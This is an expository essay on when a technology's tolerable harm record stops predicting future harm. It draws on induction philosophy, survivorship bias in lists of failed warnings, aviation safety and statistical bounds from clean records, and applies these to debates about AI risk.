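# When past tolerable harms of a technology stop predicting its future harms

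## The argument from a tolerable record and what it assumes

The track-record argument is the inference that a technology's harms will stay tolerable relative to its benefits because they have been so until now. Cars are a familiar example. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation Mistakes of Omission and Commission* argues that if American officials had studied the car in 1890 and correctly forecast that it would one day kill more than 50,000 people a year and injure perhaps a million, they would surely never have approved it. Yet it also says that society is clearly willing to live with this toll, "large and horrible as it is". Applied to cars, the track-record argument is that people have driven for well over a century and most of them think the car worth its deaths, so another few decades of driving should be bearable too.

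In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to quantify this kind of reasoning. He used accident statistics to work out how much risk Americans had accepted for how much benefit, hoping that the pattern would guide national decisions about large new technologies. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined his figures and quoted two assumptions he had stated. One was that national accident records are adequate to reveal consistent patterns of deaths. The other was that the preferences and costs in those records are "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes". Otway and Cohen objected that technological development is changing society rapidly. Their objection concerned attitudes to risk, but it applies at least as well to the harms themselves.

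### Five premises

Starr's two assumptions are a start. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Harm so far has been tolerable relative to benefit.
2. Future harm will come from the same process as past harm.
3. The record is long enough to show how bad the harm can get.
4. The harm already caused is already visible.
5. People can repair the errors they make.

The conclusion is that harm will go on being tolerable relative to benefit.

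"Tolerable" here refers to a harm-benefit ratio, meaning expected harm divided by expected benefit over a stated period and population. Both quantities are hard to measure. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how far national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries came to only about $100 a head. They did not claim that either figure was correct, but the choice between them changes the ratio tenfold for the same estimate of harm. They also warned against reading too much into past acceptance. People decide based on the risks they perceive, often inaccurately, while accident statistics record only the actual risks, so a public that put up with a hazard may not have known about it.

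Future harm comes from the same process as past harm only if that process is stable, meaning that its chances of producing each size of harm do not change between the record and the future. The results of a stable process can still vary, as the throws of a pair of dice do, so a stable technology can have terrible years. The premise fails when there is a regime change, a change in the process that produces harm, after which rates from the old record no longer apply. The change can come from outside, as when attacks on a system become cheaper. It can also come from the good record itself, when people who have seen no accidents begin to take more risk, or from the technology, when it gains new abilities.

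A record that is too small cannot show how bad the harms can get. The problem is worse when harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. Latency, the delay between an exposure and its visible harm, undermines the premise that past harm is already known, because each year of use adds to the known benefits at once but to the known harms much later.

The premise that people can repair harm fails when the harm is irreversible, meaning that no acceptable later action can undo it. If the process changes or the record is too short, the forecast is wrong, and how badly the mistake hurts people depends on whether they can repair the damage. Repair also helps to explain why so many records look good, since people notice harms, find their causes and fix them. A technology could therefore lose its good record if people fixed its harms more slowly, even if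 nothing else changed.

### From other technologies, or from its own past

The argument has two forms. The cross-technology form is that railways and electricity frightened people but turned out tolerable, so a new technology will too. The own-history form is that a technology that has run for fifteen years without disaster should run for another fifteen without one. The philosopher David Hume questioned both kinds of inference in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), where he asked why experience "should be extended to future times, and to other objects".

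The two forms of the argument are easy to confuse, but they have different weaknesses. The cross-technology form draws on many cases, but it is doubtful how closely they resemble the new technology. The own-history form makes a much closer comparison, but often has only a few years of evidence. Someone who is unworried about AI because earlier machines did less damage than people feared is arguing across technologies. Pointing to several years of mostly harmless chatbots is an argument from AI's own history, so showing that AI is nothing like a railway does not answer it.

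### How a flat ratio can hide a change

Expected harm is a product of three factors:

expected harm = exposure × rate of harmful events × average severity

Exposure is how much people use the technology, in miles driven, say, or queries answered. The rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and severity is the damage that an average event does. If benefit grows in step with use, exposure cancels out of the harm-benefit ratio, which leaves rate times severity, divided by the benefit of a single use. So a flat ratio means only that a product has held still. Its factors may have moved a long way. Take an invented device that brings one dollar of benefit each time someone uses it:

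| Situation | Uses a year | Events per million uses | Average loss per event | Expected events a year | Expected harm a year | Benefit a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 100 | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Rare events | 1 million | 1 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
| Very rare events | 1 million | 0.1 | $1 million | 0.1 | $100,000 | $1 million | 0.1 |
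| Ten times the use | 10 million | 100 | $1,000 | 1,000 | $1 million | $10 million | 0.1 |

With rare events, accidents are a hundred times less frequent than at the start and a hundred times worse. Average harm is unchanged, but a newspaper reader would probably conclude that the device had become safer. With very rare events, about nine years in ten pass without an accident. Dividing observed harm by benefit gives zero in those years and 1 in the year of an accident, which is ten times the true ratio. A short run of quiet years gives little warning of the accident. With ten times the use, the device and its ratio of harm to benefit stay the same, but a thousand accidents a year may overwhelm clinics or courts that coped with a hundred.

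### Which past cases count

To estimate the rate in that product, an analyst picks a reference class, which is a set of past cases, and applies the rate in that set to the new case. The reference class problem is that any case belongs to many such sets, the sets have different rates, and nothing in the case itself shows which set is the right one. In 1950, a planner assessing a proposed nuclear power station could have counted it among power stations, whose accidents were familiar and mostly local, or among uses of nuclear fission, of which the best known were the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both classifications were accurate, but they suggested very different levels of future harm.

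A single case in the comparison can change the result a great deal. Starr had proposed that the risk people accept rises roughly as the cube of the benefit. For risks people do not choose, he drew his curve through four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Otway and Cohen noticed that he had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and had placed that point arbitrarily. When they dropped it and refitted the curve, the exponent rose from three to about six. They did not trust their own curve either, because it had too few points to support it.

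Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from predicting many together, and argue that the reference class problem is more manageable at scale. An insurer with a million drivers can check its reference classes against a million outcomes. But someone who asks whether a whole technology will stay tolerable has only one case, so the problem remains.

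### What would justify the inference

Hume thought that no reasoning could supply the step from "it has been so" to "it will be so". Logic cannot supply it, because people can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature might change. An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already presupposes that the future will resemble the past. Bread, his example, has nourished people until now, but they see only its colour and texture, and whatever makes it nourishing could change while its appearance stayed the same. A regime change can go unnoticed in the same way. Hume still accepted the authority of experience, writing that only "a fool or madman" would dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he accepted that people draw such inferences and asked what their foundation was.

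Bertrand Russell (1912), in *On Induction*, describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The killing broke the pattern of the chicken's days, but it was part of the farmer's plan, which had always been to feed the bird and then eat it. A look at earlier chickens on the farm would have shown this, so the lives of chickens would have been a better reference class than the days of one chicken's life. Whether a disaster counts as a regime change, or as part of a stable process that the record was too short to contain, can depend on the observer's perspective.

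Russell also addressed the reply that induction has worked well so far. Past futures have regularly resembled the past, but the doubt concerns futures still to come. The claim that forecasts of tolerable harm have always come true has the same weakness, because it is also a track record. Russell did accept that further facts can change what a record supports. Someone who has seen many white swans has good grounds to expect the next one to be white, but weaker grounds after learning that colour varies a lot within many animal species.

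In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) argued that every inductive inference is justified by facts of that sort about the case, and none by a universal rule. He compared the inference that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with the inference that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two have the same form, yet chemists rely on the first after measuring a few samples, and nobody should rely on the second. Samples of an element such as bismuth are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even elements have exceptions, since sulphur comes in forms with different melting points.

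A defender of a good record therefore has to name the fact that makes future uses of this technology like past ones, so that other people can check it, but doesn't have to prove that good records in general predict good futures. Norton says the advantage is that the risk of error moves from the rule, where it is very hard to judge, to a fact, where more evidence can reduce it. For car crashes, the facts are easy to name. A collision can do only as much damage as the cars' weight and speed allow, so no single accident will kill a million people as long as cars crash a few at a time. The police count most of the dead within weeks, and manufacturers can recall a bad design. These facts support the forecast more than the length of the record does, but they cover only crashes. A forecast about harm from exhaust fumes would need its own supporting facts.

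Hume's problem returns as the question of how anyone knows the licensing fact. Norton answers that other inductions support it, that other facts license those inductions, and that this chain may end harmlessly in plain experience, though he admits that exactly how it ends is an open question. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), which is sympathetic to Norton's pluralism, objects that the central disputes about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims. The track-record argument gives that view some support. Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about how long a record is long enough, because one is more afraid of blocking something useful and the other of allowing something ruinous.

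### Why rejecting the past is no answer

Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, argues against a policy similar to distrusting all inference from past to future. Such distrust may look safer because these inferences can go wrong in so many ways. He was responding to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who had argued in a video clip that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build machines smarter than people. She concluded that predictions of such AI by 2030 were baseless and that there was no rational basis for concern.

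Häggström replies that this reasoning would apply to any technology that does not exist yet, and so it proves too much. If it were sound, economists' growth forecasts would have no rational basis, since they depend mainly on new and improved technology, and neither would the letter about nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Ernest Rutherford would have been fully justified in dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, although Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. None of this shows that superhuman AI is likely, and Häggström refers readers to the technical literature on that question.

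He objects to the refusal to reason about unbuilt technology and does not dispute induction, but his objection also applies to people who do. Szilard's warning was an inference from the past, based on what physicists had already learned about atomic nuclei. A sceptic who rejects such inferences has no basis for either alarm or reassurance about a new technology, and cannot predict how safe next year's cars will be.

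Refusing to look ahead also means relying on trial and error by default. Häggström grants that trial and error has served humanity well overall, because when an inventor died in a plane crash or an explosion, others could learn from it and improve the design. That is also a track-record argument, and it depends almost entirely on people being able to correct their errors. He thinks they could lose that ability with superintelligent AI, since a system launched without human values might leave nobody to try again.

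## What the history of past technologies supports

Most people who use the track-record argument about AI use its cross-technology form. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI was no threat to human existence. He said that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers on a fast train would be unable to breathe.

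The argument was still common in the autumn of 2026, when the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published two versions of it. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026) offered history as a guide to times that feel unprecedented. *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) emphasised that people had found ways to balance the risks of technology without shutting down innovation. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, more bluntly describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine and warnings from the early 1970s that the earth could not support four billion people. Neither example concerned a new technology, and both predictions failed partly because of new technology, the much more productive wheat and rice that plant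 breeders developed.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, takes most of his examples of false alarms from war. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving unavoidably towards a nuclear war. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. Mueller also cites a British prime minister's warning, after the gas attacks of the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. This warning fits poorly in a list of false alarms because, although armies hardly used gas in the next war and European civilisation survived, the war killed tens of millions of people.

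Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade are hard to refute, because if humanity survives, they can say they were 90 percent right. He has a point, but it also weakens his own list. If ten independent warnings each correctly gave a 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance that no disaster happened would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A run of survivals is therefore good evidence against people who predict disaster as confidently as Morgenthau did, but poor evidence against people who warn of a one-in-ten chance.

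A better version of the argument relies on life expectancy and doesn't assume that anyone was foolish. Over the last two centuries, while people adopted most of the technologies in question, average life expectancy worldwide rose from about thirty years to more than seventy. That average includes the people killed by cars, factories and bad medicines, so the argument doesn't depend on choosing flattering examples. Defenders of the argument can also explain why the harms stayed bearable. In an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem." He thought that demanding a safe AI design before anyone had invented human-level AI was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. Engineers later put enormous effort into making turbojets safe, and people now fly without worrying about them.

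### How people compile lists of failed warnings

Andreessen took his history of panics from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old press cuttings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* gives the project's stated purpose as reminding people of the "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic" that often greet new things. According to an essay in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, the cuttings cover typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, with the alarming passages highlighted. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. Andreessen concedes that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about and that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, but he doesn't list those technologies.

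An archive of failed warnings leaves out the warnings that came true, so it can't be used to calculate what share of warnings failed. If 300 warnings failed and 20 came true, 94 percent failed, and a new warning deserves some suspicion. If 300 failed and 900 came true, only 25 percent failed. Even the correct share wouldn't measure how severe the harms were when warnings came true. A forum user writing as marcel2 suggested that somebody fund a dataset of past predictions of technological catastrophe, and noted that there seemed to be none. One suggested variable was whether several people working on the technology had thought it dangerous, which would separate engineers' warnings from newspaper columnists' complaints.

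Writing, printing, trains and computers all drew warnings, and people still use all of them. Relying on such examples is survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that survived as if they were all the cases. Airlines gave up on passenger airships after the British airship R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, so airships are missing from the usual lists of things people once needlessly feared. Leaded petrol and asbestos, whose harms took decades to establish, are missing too. LeCun himself gave another example when he told The Hub that engineers in the 1950s had thought seriously about nuclear-powered cars and rockets and had abandoned them as too dangerous. He took this as reassurance that people would drop AI if they could not make it safe, but it also means that warnings about nuclear cars were right.

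The filter removes every correct warning of human extinction, because no one would be alive to look back on one. People would therefore find that every past warning of extinction had been wrong, whether the risk had been tiny or considerable.

Without the full set of cases, a few failed predictions show only that predictions can fail. How much an example should change someone's mind depends on how it was chosen. If a warning drawn at random from all past warnings turned out to be false, it would be a small piece of evidence that false alarms are common. A warning picked because it was false is hardly evidence at all, since a determined searcher could find one whether false alarms were common or rare. The same objection applies to people who worry about AI and like to cite Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. That example shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible,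 but not how often that happens.

### Were people really afraid of trains?

Some Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains could injure the brain and bring on sudden madness. Newspapers ran stories about violent lunatics in railway carriages, and some railway by-laws made "insane persons" travel in a separate compartment. The scare was mistaken. But the doctors feared for the passengers, and there is no sign that they or any other experts thought trains might destroy civilisation. Passenger numbers kept growing through the later nineteenth century, so the scare did not put off the wider public either.

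Early fears of electricity were also local, and some were sensible. In 1889, after New Yorkers watched a lineman, John Feeks, die among the wires above a city street, they demanded that the companies bury the cables. The closest match to a fear of apocalypse came in 2008, when a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists examined the idea and almost unanimously rejected it. With AI, some of the field's own experts are giving the warning, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest prize with LeCun. He may be wrong, but passengers' fears of suffocation are a poor comparison for his warning.

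algon33, in *The doomers were right*, a 2025 essay, takes the opposite line and argues that many of the mocked warnings came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Coffee houses did breed revolution, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. The essay also says that television and the Internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is a much larger claim than the one about weavers. Critics of this approach answer that anyone can pick examples in either direction. In the 1980s, for instance, some Christians warned that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism, and it did not.

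The essay's count of hits and misses is no better than the archive's. The essay is more useful for distinguishing harms that never came from harms that came and that people now accept. Only the second finding is about a harm-benefit ratio, and most of the people who judge that ratio grew up afterwards. A handloom weaver who lost his living in the 1820s might have judged it differently from his great-grandchildren, who could afford more clothes.

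### Is a presumption in favour of technology still reasonable?

A defender can stop relying on lists of past panics and still argue that most technologies have been good for people, so a new one probably will be too. This is a rule of thumb, like the rule that lying is wrong, and those who hold it expect strong evidence to override it sometimes. They can also defend using a class as broad as all technologies, because nobody has data on the long-run effects of superhuman AI. A narrower class, such as self-replicating weapons, contains very few cases, and putting AI in it would assume much of what is in dispute. If many people tend to look for the dark side of anything new, the rule also helps to correct that tendency.

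The usual objection is that "technology" is too mixed a category to have a useful rate of harm, since it includes ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nerve gas. People who say that technology has been good usually leave weapons out, and governments have banned or restricted several kinds of weapon without obvious loss to anyone. In Norton's terms, "technology" is more like wax, whose melting point varies from sample to sample, than like bismuth, which has a single melting point.

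A more serious difficulty is that the presumption is about whether AI will probably be good, while people are usually arguing about whether its risks are acceptable. Someone might think that AI has a 90 percent chance of being the best technology ever invented and a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That person agrees that AI will probably be good, but may still find the risk unacceptable. The presumption is a reasonable place to start when the worst outcome is about as bad as the worst outcomes of earlier technologies, but it gives little help in deciding whether AI meets that condition.

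### Checking the alleged false alarms

Researchers have checked a large set of alleged false alarms in health and environmental regulation. Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a hazard before it is proven, say it leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples, and found 88 alleged cases. Hansen and Tickner later explained in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of these came from a few books by critics. The list is unusual because its compilers were looking for warnings that were wrong.

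To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not there. The researchers checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then against national reviews, and against journal articles where there were neither. They sorted the cases like this:

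| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

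The four false positives caused different kinds of harm. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, which covered 107 cases and six deaths by mid-December. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that appears not to apply to people. American agencies also held back food irradiation for years after the evidence showed that it was safe for consumers. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that turned out to be much milder than it had been the year before.

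Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected to the criteria. He thought they classed many highly uncertain risks as "real" without demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, or disputed statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, some of the 28 cases belong in another category. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the main result.

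The study's definition of a false alarm excludes every alarm that regulators ignored, so four out of 88 doesn't mean that only 5 percent of warnings are false. The four don't include the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, although it was false and led parents to leave children unvaccinated. A hostile reader could count all the disputed cases and all the unregulated alarms as false and reach 47 of 88, or more with Cox's objections. Forty-seven is just over half of a list that consists entirely of alleged false alarms. So the study cannot provide the missing proportion of true warnings to false ones, but it gives good reason to check any list of famous false alarms before relying on it.

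Some of the cases also show that a correct warning can later look like a mistake when the harm stays small partly because people believed the warning. In the late 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, because scientists had found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds. They decided against a ban but made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the harmful compounds within a year of the start of a monitoring programme. Critics later called the episode one of the great unfounded health scares. The fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 has a similar reputation, although programmers had spent years correcting the dates in old software.

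### Why many harms stayed tolerable

The bacon case is an example of a correction loop, in which people notice a harm, find its cause, respond to it and repair what went wrong. Commercial aviation has perhaps the best correction loop, and how turbojets became safe is relevant here because LeCun chose them for his comparison.

Near misses are easier to overlook than crashes. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a Virginia ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential, voluntary reporting system for all of American aviation. American operators must also notify federal investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire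 in flight. European law requires pilots, engineers and controllers to report a long list of occurrences within 72 hours.

**Finding the cause.** Under international rules, accident investigators work to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. Investigators also need physical evidence. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In January 1954, one broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers who suspected a fire made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later, another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly, to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. The cause of the crashes was metal fatigue, which the earlier changes had not addressed.

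Someone must have the power to ground a faulty aircraft and be willing to use that power. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators told pilots how to handle the fault but let the model keep flying. Authorities around the world grounded the fleet only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the total deaths to 346.

**Repairing.** No one can undo the deaths, so repair here means fixing the activity that caused them. De Havilland strengthened the Comet, which returned to airline service in 1958, and other manufacturers learned from its failure without repeating it. Boeing rewrote the 737 MAX's flight-control software before American regulators let the plane carry passengers again.

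Arnold Barnett of MIT and his co-author Jan Reig Torra have worked out how the risk to passengers changed worldwide while this loop was running:

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell nearly fortyfold between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022. Meanwhile, the number of boardings grew enormously, to about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the 1968–1977 rate, that much flying would kill about 13,000 passengers a year, which the public probably wouldn't consider tolerable. At the 2018–2022 rate, it would kill about 330. Better engines and navigation account for some of the fall, and manufacturers would have made some of those improvements anyway. Still, someone who expected in 1970 that flying would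 stay acceptable would have been right largely because other people were about to make it safer.

Aviation's safety record therefore partly reflects the loop. A good test is to compare countries where the loop is stronger with those where it is weaker. Airlines fly the same Boeing and Airbus models almost everywhere, yet Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 the risk of death per boarding was more than thirty times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Weaker oversight, poorer airports and older fleets probably each explain part of the gap. Whatever the mix of causes, an aircraft model's safety record in one country doesn't automatically carry over to another.

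One technology's safety record is even less likely to predict another's unless people can correct the failures of both in similar ways. Aviation failures were relatively easy to correct because each accident destroyed one or two aircraft, the failure was obvious at once, the wreckage usually contained evidence of the cause, and regulators could ground the rest of the fleet while investigators looked for it. Comparing AI with turbojets amounts to predicting that people will be able to catch and correct AI's failures in much the same way. The safety of turbojets is very little evidence for that prediction.

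## How much safety a record without accidents can show

If a technology has a short record with no accidents, a simple calculation gives the highest accident rate consistent with that record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of causing an accident each time someone uses it, and that what happens in one use has no effect on the next. It gets through one use safely with probability 1 − p, and through n uses with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. To find the largest p that is still believable, set the chance of a clean record at 5 percent:

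(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If surgeons perform an operation 300 times without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1 in 100. At any higher risk, fewer than one in twenty runs of 300 operations would be free of deaths, so statisticians call 1 in 100 a 95 percent upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of operations without a death. The probability that the risk is below 1 in 100 may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what people knew about the operation beforehand.

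By the same rule, a technology that has run for fifteen years without a disaster could have a yearly risk of about 20 percent. The exact figure is 18 percent, because the shortcut is less accurate for short records. At 18 percent a year, the chance of fifteen years without a disaster is 5 percent. Few people would believe the risk is that high, but their reasons would have to come from evidence other than the fifteen-year record. The rule also covers only how often accidents happen, not how severe they are, and for some hazards severity varies enormously between events.

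In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock used the formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than the average American driver. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

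If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only set an upper limit on it, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The rarest harms take longest to measure, and they are often the ones people most want to know about. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported for every 100 million miles, so about two months of injury-free driving would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries.

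### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Aviation's safety target is much stricter than matching the average driver. Catastrophic failures of a critical system must be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that one system met the target. That is about 340,000 years for a single copy, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

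Engineers fix the faults they find during testing, so the program improves as the test goes on. Littlewood and Strigini used failure data from a command and control system to show how slow this improvement is. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

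This is probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Once engineers have removed those, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Engineers who have tested a steel cable under several loads can usually estimate how it will behave under a load in between, but a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an obscure combination of events.

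Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical models of a system's structure and evidence of good engineering practice. They concluded that even all these kinds of evidence together could not confirm such low failure rates for complex software. A program might still meet the target without anyone being able to show it. A proof that the program had no faults would avoid this difficulty, but in 1993 engineers could seldom produce one for complex software.

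*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes different ways regulators have dealt with this. Western aviation authorities ask developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, and don't ask for statistics on design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice as well as independent checks, including statistical testing, but it has usually applied this approach to systems with less extreme targets.

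### Combining a clean record with earlier confidence

An observer who knew only a machine's record might begin by treating every probability of an accident per use, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n safe uses, the observer should put the chance that the next m uses are all safe at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That chance is about a half for n more uses and about a sixth for 5n more.

The people who put a machine into service usually know much more, since they have inspected the design and tested the parts. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much that knowledge adds. They start with the probability P, before any use, that the system has no dangerous fault. A system without such a fault will never cause an accident through its design. A system with one has an unknown chance q of causing an accident at each use.

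Textbook Bayesian statistics, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, requires a starting probability for every possible value of q. Analysts often take these probabilities from a mathematically convenient curve they can't justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they instead assume whichever q makes the future look worst.

Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past record by luck. Counting both possibilities, the chance of a clean record was P + (1 − P)x. Now suppose that future use will be k times past use. Each further stretch as long as the past record multiplies a faulty system's chance of survival by another x, so the chance of getting through past and future together is P + (1 − P)x^(k+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a safe future after a clean past:

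[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, this becomes (0.9 + 0.1x⁶)/(0.9 + 0.1x), which has these values:

| Chance that a faulty system would have survived the past record (x) | Chance that the system is faulty, given the clean record | Chance of no accident over five times the past use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 94.9% |
| 69% | 7.1% | 94.0% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 96.3% |
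| 99% | 9.9% | 99.5% |

A fault that often causes accidents would probably have shown itself already, and one that very rarely does will probably stay hidden for a long time yet. The worst case is a fault in between, which had a 69 percent chance of staying hidden so far and has only a 16 percent chance of staying hidden through the next five stretches. If the record is 1,000 trips, this fault would cause an accident about once in 2,700 trips. Uncertainty about the fault's accident rate can't make the result worse than this case, so the chance of no accident in the next five stretches is at least 94 percent.

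The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future use for which a clean record supports a chosen level of confidence. Here, for 94 percent confidence, it is five times the past use. Most of that confidence comes from P, which even before the first trip guaranteed a 90 percent chance of never having an accident. The record has added four points. For 95 percent confidence, P must be at least 50 percent if future use is a fifth of past use, 82 percent if the two are equal, and 95 percent if future use is a hundred times past use, in which case the record adds almost nothing.

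Much therefore depends on whether P deserves trust. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, despite expensive development and checking. They think a high P is plausible for something like a driverless mine truck with a simple safety device that brakes for obstacles, but they don't expect one for self-driving cars on public roads, whose software is complex and relies on machine learning. For those cars, they suggest replacing "no fault" with "a failure rate below some very low level", which works for an early trial, before the cars have driven far enough for even a very low rate to matter.

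### When use is growing

The horizon is measured in use, so its length in years depends on how many machines are running. If a fleet of cars stays the same size, one year without accidents supports a forecast for the next five years.

If a factory adds cars at a steady rate from the beginning, the number on the road grows in proportion to the time t, and total driving grows in proportion to t². Past and future driving together may come to six times the past driving. The fleet reaches that total when t has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. Subtracting the past period leaves a horizon of only about 1.45 times that period. After one safe year, the horizon is a little under a year and a half.

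Going from a small trial to mass production shortens the horizon even more. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run safely for two years, and that record would support another ten years with the same fleet. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to ten months. The vehicles are just as safe as before, but they will soon be driving far more than the record can support. If total use to date doubles every year, it reaches six times its present level in about 2.6 years, whether the clean record covers three years or thirty, so the horizon never gets longer.

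### New conditions and Ariane 5

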